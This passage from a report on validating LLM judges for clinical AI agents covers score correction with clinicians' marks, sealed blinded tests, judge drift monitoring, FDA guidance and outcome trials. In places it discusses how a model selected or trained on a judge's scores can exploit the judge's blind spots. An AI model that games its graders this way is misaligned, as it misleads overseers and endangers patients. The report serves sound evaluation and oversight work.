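The whole gain disappears, because version 2 only produces more of the bad answers that this judge passes. To see this, the team needs fresh marks from clinicians for each version, so that it can measure the false pass rate again. If it reuses version 1's rate of 0.10, the corrected share for version 2 is 0.63 ÷ 0.85, or 0.74, and the false gain is 14 points, more than the 12 points without any correction.

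The formula becomes unreliable when the judge passes bad answers almost as often as good ones. Some judges in the pediatric study passed 89% of unsafe answers. With a true pass rate of 0.95, the divisor is only 0.06, so any error in the observed pass rate becomes about 17 times larger. For 525 answers, 60% of them acceptable, the corrected share would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points even if s and f were known exactly. Sampling error can also produce impossible results, such as a negative share when the observed pass rate falls below the estimated false pass rate.

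If clinicians have marked a random sample, a second calculation is more precise. Suppose they mark 100 answers from version 2:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept | 57 | 3 |
| Clinicians reject | 16 | 24 |

The clinicians accept 57 of the 73 answers the judge passed (78%) and 3 of the 27 it failed (11%). The team applies these shares to all the answers the judge graded:

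p = 0.73 × 0.78 + 0.27 × 0.11 = 0.60

This version suits a random audit because it still works if clinicians check passed and failed answers at different rates. The first formula is better when the team has deliberately added bad answers to the sample, as long as those answers are typical of the agent's bad answers. Using either formula in the other situation biases the result.

The corrected score estimates the share of answers that these clinicians would accept. If a stricter group had marked the sample, the score would be lower. The same clinicians should therefore mark answers from both versions of the agent, mixed into one batch, without knowing which version produced each answer.

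### How many answers clinicians need to mark

Abou Mrad and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on the statistics of imperfect judges, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* by Lee, Zeng and colleagues and *Noisy but Valid* by Feng and colleagues. The main problem is that a corrected score contains the uncertainty of three estimates, q, s and f. The standard rules for combining errors give an approximate standard error for the first formula:

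SE = √[q(1 − q)/N + p² × s(1 − s)/A + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/U] ÷ (s − f)

N is the number of answers the judge graded. A and U are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable answers in the clinicians' sample, which the formula treats as separate from the N answers.

Suppose the judge grades 525 answers from each version and clinicians rate 100 more, finding 60 acceptable and 40 unacceptable. The standard error is 3.9 points for version 1 and 7.3 points for version 2. More than half of version 2's variance comes from the false pass rate, which is estimated from only the 40 unacceptable answers.

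The next table gives the standard error, in points, of the difference between the two versions for each of the two corrections and for the clinicians' marks alone.

| Answers marked per version | Clinicians' marks alone | First formula | Second calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 5.2 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

With a judge this lenient towards version 2, the first formula is less precise than using the clinicians' marks alone. The second calculation, with 100 marks per version, is about as precise as 180 marks without the judge. If the false pass rate were 0.10 for both versions, the first formula would also be more precise than the clinicians' marks alone, with an error of 5.5 points at 100 marks.

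Having the judge grade more answers hardly helps, because most of the error comes from the clinicians' sample. Even with an unlimited number of judge-graded answers, the first formula's error at 100 marks would fall only from 8.3 to 7.1 points.

These errors are large compared with the gains that developers usually report. With 100 marks per version, the second calculation can reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, but a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. Having clinicians mark both versions' answers to the same cases reduces the error. Each important criterion also needs enough marks. If only one answer in 20 breaks a safety rule, a random sample of 100 contains about five examples, too few to measure the judge's false pass rate on that rule.

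### Panels of judges

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges passes 20% of unacceptable answers. A majority vote passes only 10.4% if their errors are independent, but still passes 20% if all three are wrong about the same answers. A majority vote can even pass more bad answers than a single judge would. If three independent judges each pass 89% of unsafe answers, the majority passes about 97%.

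For safety criteria, a team can instead fail an answer if any judge fails it. If three judges make independent errors and each passes 20% of unacceptable answers, the panel would pass only 0.8% of them. But if each judge passes 95% of acceptable answers, the panel would pass only 86%. The stricter rule also does not protect against errors that all the judges share.

The pediatric study suggested that real judges share errors, since its judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, point to training data as a likely cause. If the agent and the judge come from the same model family, they probably have the same gaps in knowledge, so the judge will miss the errors those gaps cause. Two judges with the same gap will agree even when both are wrong, so their agreement can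 be mistaken for accuracy.

*PatientAgentBench* tested larger panels of judges, but the weaker models matched clinicians poorly and made the panel less accurate. It settled on two strong models, which also rank first and second among the ten agents tested. The judges did not see which model had produced each conversation, but they may still favor a style like their own. Having clinicians score a random sample of each model's conversations would show whether the ranking holds.

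### How many studies check their judge

Many healthcare studies use an LLM judge without such a check. Li, Akhtar and colleagues found 49 studies with LLM judges, published between 2023 and early 2026. In 13 of them, no human expert took part in the validation. The other 36 used a median of three experts, and only five of the 49 had 20 or more. Only 13 of the 49 reported any test for bias. In 27 studies, all the judges were GPT models.

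*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger review covering 134 studies, is more encouraging. It reports that judges often show moderate to strong agreement with experts, although this varies considerably between tasks. But that conclusion comes only from studies that compared their judge with people, which may not be typical.

Agreement between automated judges and clinicians depends heavily on the type of task. In the review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 for structured documentation and from 0.47 to 0.90 for diagnostic reasoning. These ranges combine different measures of agreement, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a judge validated on clinical notes needs to be validated again before it grades diagnoses. Low agreement on diagnostic reasoning does not always mean the judge is wrong, because physicians also disagree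 with one another about such answers. In those cases, having more clinicians rate each answer will improve the comparison more than a better judge would.

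## Testing a higher-scoring version before and after release

Correcting a judge's scores with clinicians' marks gives a better estimate of each version's quality, but the team still has to decide whether to release the new version. Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that the judge's scores are not enough to decide this if the team used them to choose the new version's prompt or train its model. The judge is then part of the intervention, and the main evidence for the change has to come from elsewhere.

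They reason that a judge's validation covers only answers like those in the validation sample. Selection favors answers whose errors the judge overlooks, so the new version's answers may contain more of these errors than the sample did. Even a judge that was accurate in validation may therefore be unsuitable for both selecting the new version and testing it. The experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that a grader's agreement with experts before training poorly predicts how well it resists exploitation.

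### Informing, selecting and training

The evidence a team needs depends on how it uses the judge's output. The table applies the three uses to an AI scribe.

| Use | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Clinicians see the judge's score beside a note they are already reviewing | A comparison of the judge with clinicians |
| Select | The scores decide which prompt goes live or which notes clinicians review | The same comparison and an independent test of the change |
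| Train | The scores serve as rewards or labels that alter the model's weights | The same comparison and test, with a prospective evaluation for high-risk uses |

Whether the judge's scores inform a change or select it depends on who supplies the evidence for the change. A clinician who reads a faulty note and decides what to fix is directing the repair. But if a manager compares two average scores and keeps the higher-scoring version, the judge's scores have determined the choice, even if nobody on the team would describe it that way. Using scores to decide which notes to send to clinicians also counts as selecting, because clinicians can only fix problems in notes they see.

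Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that models trained on judges' scores for high-risk, open-ended clinical decisions remain investigational until an independent prospective study supports their use. They also recommend that a developer who claims a judge's labels can safely replace clinicians' labels train two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and compare them. Among the clinical models they reviewed, they found no prospective comparison of this kind that used measures independent of the training judge. A hospital that buys a finished model can't run this comparison and can only test the model against current care.

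### A sealed, blinded comparison

The independent test starts with a sealed set of cases that have never influenced the agent's development or selection. The old and new versions both answer every case in the same harness.

Before anyone sees the results, the team writes down what it will measure and what result would justify release. The measure has to match the claim, whether that is better notes, decisions or outcomes.

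The assessors should have had no part in developing the judge or choosing the new version. They mark the notes without knowing which version wrote them or how the judge scored them. If one version writes much longer notes, the assessors may still be able to tell the versions apart. Asking them afterwards to guess which version wrote each note helps check for this. If they guess correctly far more than half the time, their expectations could have influenced the marks.

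The team needs to measure harms and subgroup results separately, because a gain in average quality can outweigh harms or worse results for a subgroup in a combined score. The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm the change could do, how many patients and decisions it affects, how closely clinicians supervise the agent, and how quickly the team can reverse the change.

### A non-inferiority decision

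To show that the new version is better, the team must find an advantage larger than chance would explain. For harms, the team often needs to show only that the new version is not worse by more than a tolerable amount, called the non-inferiority margin.

In this invented example, a new scribe prompt scores higher than the old one with the judge. The team decides in advance to accept a rise of less than 3 percentage points in the share of notes with an important omission. Each version writes notes for the same 400 sealed consultations, and blinded clinicians mark the notes.

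| | New version: omission | New version: no omission |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: omission | 20 | 20 |
| Old version: no omission | 24 | 336 |

The old version left out something important in 40 notes (10%) and the new one in 44 (11%), a difference of 1 point. Only the 44 consultations on which the versions differ contribute to that difference, and its standard error is:

√[24 + 20 − (24 − 20)² ÷ 400] ÷ 400 = 0.0166, or about 1.7 points

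The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.2 to +4.2 points. Its upper end exceeds the 3-point margin, so the team has not shown non-inferiority. The difference is not statistically significant either, but that does not prove the versions are equally safe, because the data are compatible with about four additional faulty notes in every 100.

If a test on 1,600 consultations produced the same percentages, the interval would run from −0.6 to +2.6 points and the new version would pass. It would also pass with 400 consultations if the team had set the margin at 5 points, so the team must choose the margin before seeing the results.

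The margin also has to suit the scale of use. Abou Mrad and colleagues mention a vendor whose system drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. At one million notes a week, a 3-point margin would allow up to 30,000 extra faulty notes.

The total also doesn't show which omissions changed. If six of the 24 new omissions concern instructions to seek emergency care and none of the 20 corrected ones do, the new version may be much more dangerous than a 1-point difference suggests. Estimates for small subgroups are also less precise. If 40 of the 400 patients needed an interpreter and the versions differed as often for them as for the other patients, the interval for that group would be about 10 points either way. The team would have to add more such patients to learn anything useful about them.

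### How a sealed set wears out

A sealed set is no longer independent once developers use its results to guide further changes. If they read the notes that failed and write instructions to fix those failures, the next version will do better on those consultations than on new ones.

Repeated attempts make it more likely that a worse version will pass, even if the developers learn only whether each version passed. With a 95% interval, a version that is worse by exactly the margin has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the team submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

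Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that rotating the cases does not solve this. Fresh cases prevent the team from fitting a version to particular patients, but the team still gets ten chances to pass by luck. They propose either never using the release cases to select candidates or fixing a protocol in advance that limits what the team learns from repeated tests. For instance, a team that plans up to ten attempts could require stronger evidence each time, so that a version at the margin has only a 0.25% chance of passing. This keeps the chance of any false pass at or below 2.5%, but each attempt needs more cases.

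### Changes in the judge after release

After release, a rise or fall in the score can mean that the agent's performance has changed, that the judge has become more lenient or stricter, or that the patients have changed.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared four sizes of one open model and four successive releases of another as judges of four sets of non-medical answers that people had already rated (*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*). Of 18 comparisons between neighboring versions, only two showed a reliable gain in accuracy, both from the smallest open model to the next size up. No judge was the most accurate on all four sets. Judges with similar accuracy are not necessarily interchangeable. If two judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts but never err on the same answer, they disagree on 40% of the answers.

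In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new judge versions score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change and match a remedy to each.

- The general level of the scores moves. Qwen 3.6 scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5. Calibration can correct a shift of this kind on average.
- The order changes. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, which no general correction can undo. The team has to score the old material again with the new judge or keep the old judge.
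- The scores stop distinguishing good from bad. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific reasons for each one. The team should not use such a judge.

They propose auditing the new judge with about 200 calls on known cases to identify which kind of change has occurred. In one later trial, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 and placed 33% of the proposals on the opposite side of the cutoff from GPT-5.4. Calibration reduced this to 19%. The proposals were not medical, but GPT-5.4 is also the judge behind the published HealthBench Professional scores, so switching to GPT-5.5 there would call for the same check.

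Some verdicts change between runs even when the judge stays the same. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had fixed-version judges grade the same items again and found that the share of items whose verdict changed differed roughly 40-fold between judges. A team therefore needs to run the old judge twice to learn how much variation is normal.

### Telling a changed agent from a changed judge

To tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge, a team can keep a fixed set of old answers that clinicians have marked and have the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Because the answers and marks stay the same, any lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge. But this fixed set cannot show whether the judge still scores answers accurately for current patients, so clinicians also need to audit a random sample of new answers.

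| Judge's scores on fixed answers | Clinicians' audit of fresh answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Quality is stable | The judge has changed |
| Stable | Quality falls | The agent or the patients have changed |
| Shift | Quality falls | Both the judge and the agent or patients have changed |
| Stable | Quality is stable, but the judge disagrees more often | The judge fits the current cases less well |

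Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the fixed-case method on conversations with AI assistants and on text summaries. A strong judge scored 30% of the incoming items. After every fifth item, it also re-scored one of 200 fixed items that people had rated.

The method tests the assumption that the judge is unchanged by betting against it. Each bet starts with a stake of 1. With each new score, the stake grows if the gap between the judge and the human ratings moves in the predicted direction and shrinks if it moves the other way. For the assistant conversations there were ten bets, one for each direction on each of five qualities. If the judge has not changed, each stake has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, so the chance of a false alarm at 100 on any of the ten is at most 10%, however often the team checks.

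Li compared this with the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after each new score. On assistant conversations, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed, because each test adds another chance of error.

To detect a change of judge, the fixed set has to be large enough and re-scored often enough. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the conversations and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 fixed items, re-scored a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on the conversations and 4 of 60 on the summaries. Detection was also slow, taking about 500 items on average.

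A stricter judge is a bigger problem because its lower scores make a healthy agent look worse. Li's rule therefore attributes a fall in the agent's scores to the judge if the fixed items trigger an alarm before the fall does, or up to 300 items later. When Li told the judge to grade more strictly, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on the conversations and in every run on the summaries. With too few fixed items and a large simulated change in the judge, it wrongly identified the agent as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

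The rule also attributes a change in score to the judge when both the judge and the agent have changed, so a real decline in the agent can go unnoticed until clinicians review new answers. The fixed marks can also go out of date. When a guideline changes the recommended dose of a drug, an updated judge may correctly disagree with the old marks.

### A cumulative-sum chart

The random audits produce a regular count of how often the judge and the clinicians disagree. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses in that count, so it can reveal a lasting change too small to notice in any single week. Risk-adjusted CUSUM charts are already used to monitor surgical performance, and Abou Mrad and colleagues propose using the method to track disagreement with the judge.

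For example, clinicians audit 50 random notes a week and normally disagree with the judge on five. The team wants to know if the rate doubles to ten. It chooses 7, a value roughly midway between the two, and updates the sum every week:

new sum = old sum + disagreements − 7, or zero if the result is negative

An alarm sounds when the sum reaches 7.

| Week | Disagreements | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
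| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 8. A rule that reacted only to 11 or more disagreements in one week would have missed the change, and it would also produce a false alarm about once every two years. When the disagreement rate is stable at 10%, the chart produces a false alarm about once every 600 weeks. If the rate doubles, the chart takes about three weeks on average to raise an alarm.

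The alarm does not identify the cause, so the team still has to re-score the fixed cases and check the direction of the disagreements. It is more worrying when clinicians reject notes that the judge passed than when they accept notes that it failed. The chart can also stay flat while care gets worse. If the agent makes more errors and the judge catches them, disagreement may not rise, so the team should also chart how many notes the clinicians reject.

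Abou Mrad and colleagues also want teams to decide in advance which conditions would require withdrawing a version, and to apply them even if the judge's scores are improving. A faulty judge can be harder to withdraw than a faulty agent. If the judge blocks unsafe answers or flags urgent cases, switching it off removes a safeguard, so the team needs a tested substitute.

### FDA's guidance and its open questions

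In the United States, developers of AI medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain updates in advance by submitting a plan for them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the developer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria.

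The guidance also calls for a justified reference standard and test data kept separate from development. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, it sets no thresholds for validating an LLM judge. They propose that developers document an independent clinical evaluation as part of the plan whenever such a judge has selected the update.

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. It describes benchmark tests of the finished device, followed where necessary by what FDA calls clinical confirmation. The options range from tests on past patient data to prospective studies, and include shadow deployment, in which the device runs on real cases but its output is not used in care.

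*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory services, quotes the FDA paper's passages on graders. FDA wants expert graders to be independent of the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model, and would expect the same of an LLM judge. A strict reading would rule out an OpenAI judge for an agent that runs on an OpenAI model, the setup used for the published ChatGPT for Clinicians score. FDA also suggests retesting modified devices on the same abilities, and asks how developers should handle updates to a model they do not control.

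FDA has not settled its policy on generative AI-enabled medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA would scale the evidence to a device's risk but does not specify how much each level of risk requires. Lenz (2026) objects in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA's discussion paper offers no method for deriving acceptance criteria when a device's output varies. FDA has also not stated what evidence a judge-selected change needs, and some agents, including AI scribes, may not count as medical devices. The comment period ended on October 19, 2026, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

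### The cost of independent testing

Independent testing is slow and expensive. In the scribe example, if the versions are equally good and differ on 11% of consultations, the team needs about 960 consultations for an 80% chance of meeting the 3-point margin. One clinician spending five minutes on each of the 1,920 notes would need 160 hours. A team that changes its prompt every week cannot do this for every change. The developer of the underlying model may also replace the version under test before a long study ends.

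Innolitics argues that developers should therefore do less testing before release and more monitoring afterwards. FDA is considering whether to accept this approach for some devices, though Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do so in practice. Monitoring catches problems that a study of one frozen version would miss, but only after patients have been exposed to them. Li's results also suggest that a small change can go unnoticed for hundreds of cases.

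Abou Mrad and colleagues propose matching the test to the risk. For a narrow, low-risk change, a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout may be enough. If the scribe's new prompt affects only the wording of routine notes that clinicians check before signing, a 5-point margin might be defensible, and about 345 consultations and 58 hours would be enough. A broad change that could cause serious harm and is hard to reverse, such as letting an agent adjust insulin doses without approval, needs a prospective study in the setting where clinicians will use the agent.

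Teams can also save money by testing several small changes together in one release, although a failed test then won't show which change was responsible. Shared test sets would spread the cost across developers, and Innolitics reports that FDA is considering common benchmarks. A shared set would lose its independence faster than a private one, because more developers would use its results to improve their products.

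## What studies with clinicians and patients show about higher scores

A sealed test shows whether a new version gives better answers, but only studies with clinicians and patients show whether better answers lead to better decisions or better health. Few such studies exist, and by the time their results appear, developers have usually replaced the models studied.

### General models against specialized tools

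Some evidence suggests that benchmark rankings do carry over to clinicians' own questions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two specialized tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Nature Medicine* published the comparison in June 2026, and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes it. The systems answered 500 questions from MedQA and HealthBench, and three AI models assessed the answers. The general models scored higher on both benchmarks.

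Peer reviewers objected that general models train on the answers to these public questions, which could bias the results in their favor. Oermann's team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians took part, and three of them rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did better.

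The general models therefore ranked above the specialized tools both on the benchmarks and in the physicians' ratings, and leaked answers are unlikely to explain the physicians' ratings. But five systems are too few to say much about rankings in general. Even if the physicians' order had nothing to do with the benchmarks, all three general models would finish above both specialized tools one time in ten. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that the physicians' ratings favored general models because those models write more fluently.

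Both toolmakers rejected the findings. UpToDate objected that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that the study lacked a rigorous reference standard. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and had not disclosed this conflict of interest. Oermann replied that the researchers had disclosed their interests as the journal requires. A later preprint found the opposite ranking, with physicians rating OpenEvidence above the general models in a blinded comparison. OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out that study's data collection and paid the physicians.

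The dispute is about the quality of answers, not doctors' decisions or patients' health. Ghassemi thinks there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, sees the two specialized tools as reference works and told Spichak that nobody necessarily expects a reference work to change outcomes.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

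The largest drops from how models score alone to how well people do when using them come from a randomized study of the general public. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), gave 1,298 participants medical scenarios and asked them to identify the condition and choose a course of action. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all 2024 models. The control group could use any source. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain hemorrhage, according to Reuters (2026).

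| | Correct condition | Correct course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with complete information | 95% | 56% |
| Participants using the models | 34% | 44% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than the control group. This comparison matters more than the drop from 95% to 34%, because a chatbot that led only a third of its users to the right answer could still be worthwhile if other sources led fewer people to it. A higher score for the model alone would also have made little difference to the participants' results, since that score could rise by only five points.

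The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information. A newer model might ask for the missing facts more often. The participants also worked from written scenarios, and people may describe their own symptoms differently.

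### Hidden assumptions about users

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* that such gaps arise mainly because benchmarks rest on two kinds of unstated assumptions about how people use a model.

Task assumptions are about the conversation itself. For example, a benchmark may assume that a doctor writes the question or that all the facts arrive in one message. Developers can test these assumptions by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark's cases, then write more realistic cases.

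Outcome assumptions concern what happens after the conversation. A benchmark may treat the model's answer as the final decision, although the user makes it, or treat a favorable rating as a sign of better health. Making the conversations more realistic does not test either assumption, because the benchmark still has no data on what users did next or how patients fared.

Raman and colleagues write the gap as a sum:

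performance in use − benchmark performance = sum of the effects of each assumption

They then used the Oxford data to estimate the effects by dropping one assumption at a time.

| Test condition | Correct condition | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query, in a single message | 95% | |
| Users write the query, in a single message | 83% | −12 |
| Users and model exchange several messages | 64% | −19 |
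| Users give the final answer | 34% | −30 |

The first two changes, which account for 12 and 19 of the 61 points, are task assumptions. A more realistic benchmark could therefore have revealed about half of the gap in advance. Raman and colleagues caution that these two figures could differ if the changes were made in another order, and that the split may not hold for other studies.

The last 30 points are what remained after the first two steps, so they include any error in those steps. They still suggest that much of the drop came after the model had given a correct answer. Even if every participant who answered correctly had learned the condition from the model, only 34 of every 64 correct conversations (53%) would have led to a correct answer.

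The calculation covers only one of the two outcome assumptions, that the user accepts the model's answer. Raman and colleagues illustrate the other with a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues of health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses with help from a language model, and viewed the assisted notes more favorably. But they became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. An evaluation based on the workers' opinions would have shown an improvement.

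Raman and colleagues propose a "BenchmarkCard", on which a benchmark's developers state who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the necessary facts, how many messages they allow, who makes the final decision and which outcome counts. A hospital can then compare each answer with its own plans. In their worked example, the benchmark in the Oxford study doesn't match the situation of patients seeking advice on four of these points and matches it only partly on the fifth. The card can reveal a mismatch, but measuring its effect still requires a study with users.

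The losses may be smaller when the user is a clinician, who knows which facts matter and can recognize a poor answer. Studies in clinics test this more directly.

### A diagnostic agent in a primary care clinic

AMIE is a conversational agent from Google that takes a patient's history and suggests diagnoses. In earlier simulations with actors as patients, it matched primary care doctors and surpassed them in some respects. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025.

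The patients had an urgent care appointment within the next five days. They described their problem to AMIE in a text chat, and their doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary before the visit. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations. The team then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the replies had become too slow.

The study mainly aimed to test safety and feasibility. A physician watched every conversation and could stop it under fixed criteria, such as a risk of harm to the patient. None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, though with a sample that size, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The supervising physician added a remark three times, for instance to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care.

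Eight weeks after the appointments, three physicians established a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had attended, using their records. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis in 88 cases (90%), and its first suggestion matched it in 55 (56%). These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it could depend on the judgement of a clinician who had received AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases.

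Physicians who did not know the source also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own clinicians. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE's good results in simulations therefore carried over to its diagnoses better than to its plans. The comparison was unequal because the clinicians saw the patients after AMIE did and could read its transcript.

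All 100 patients used AMIE, so the study cannot show whether it changed the clinicians' decisions or the patients' health. Clinicians who responded to a survey found the output useful for preparing, but in 16 of the 60 completed surveys they said they had not had a chance to read it.

Two further studies of medical agents appeared in June 2026. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that MIRA, an agent that works within health records, diagnosed with nearly 88% accuracy, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians. In the other study, AMIE did at least as well as 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios with several visits each. Both studies used simulations or past records, so they add evidence about the agents' output but not about patient care.

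### Clinicians' errors at Penda Health

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult checks their notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red means it has detected a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

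Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Penda had randomly chosen about half of its clinicians to receive AI Consult, a tool that ran on GPT-4o. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Some of the improvement may be better record-keeping, because the raters saw only the notes and AI Consult also warns clinicians about gaps in them.

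Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the visits with the same instructions. The table shows the relative reduction in errors according to each grader.

| Type of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The effect on treatment errors was about 70% larger when GPT-4.1 rated the visits than when physicians did. The 95% intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI's graders may give better ratings to notes that follow advice from an OpenAI model. But the physicians' ratings may also understate the effect. Two physicians who rated the same visit showed only fair agreement on whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29), and inconsistent ratings make a real difference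 look smaller. On history-taking, GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians at least as well as they agreed with one another, so ordinary agreement statistics would not have revealed the discrepancy.

How Penda introduced the tool mattered as much as the model. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors tripled, although the model was still GPT-4o. Penda had also decided against reasoning models. They score higher on difficult health questions, but they are slower and could have made the tool worse, because advice that arrives after the clinician has spoken to the patient is of little use.

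Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### Patient outcomes in the randomized trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested outcomes more rigorously at Penda's clinics. Their trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The tool still used GPT-4o, in its May 2025 release. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the study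 one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital referrals, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know a patient's group decided whether each reported event counted.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI Consult. The two groups came from different mixes of clinics, which may explain the reversal. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the trial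 did not show a benefit.

The table gives the adjusted odds ratios for several of the trial's measures. A value above 1 means the result was more common with AI Consult.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes, by physicians' rating | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Appropriate treatment plan, by physicians' rating | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct antibiotic use in patients with fever | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
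| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Hospitalization or death | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

Only the ratings of the notes clearly improved. Specific decisions, such as prescribing antibiotics or diagnosing high blood pressure, did not change measurably. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

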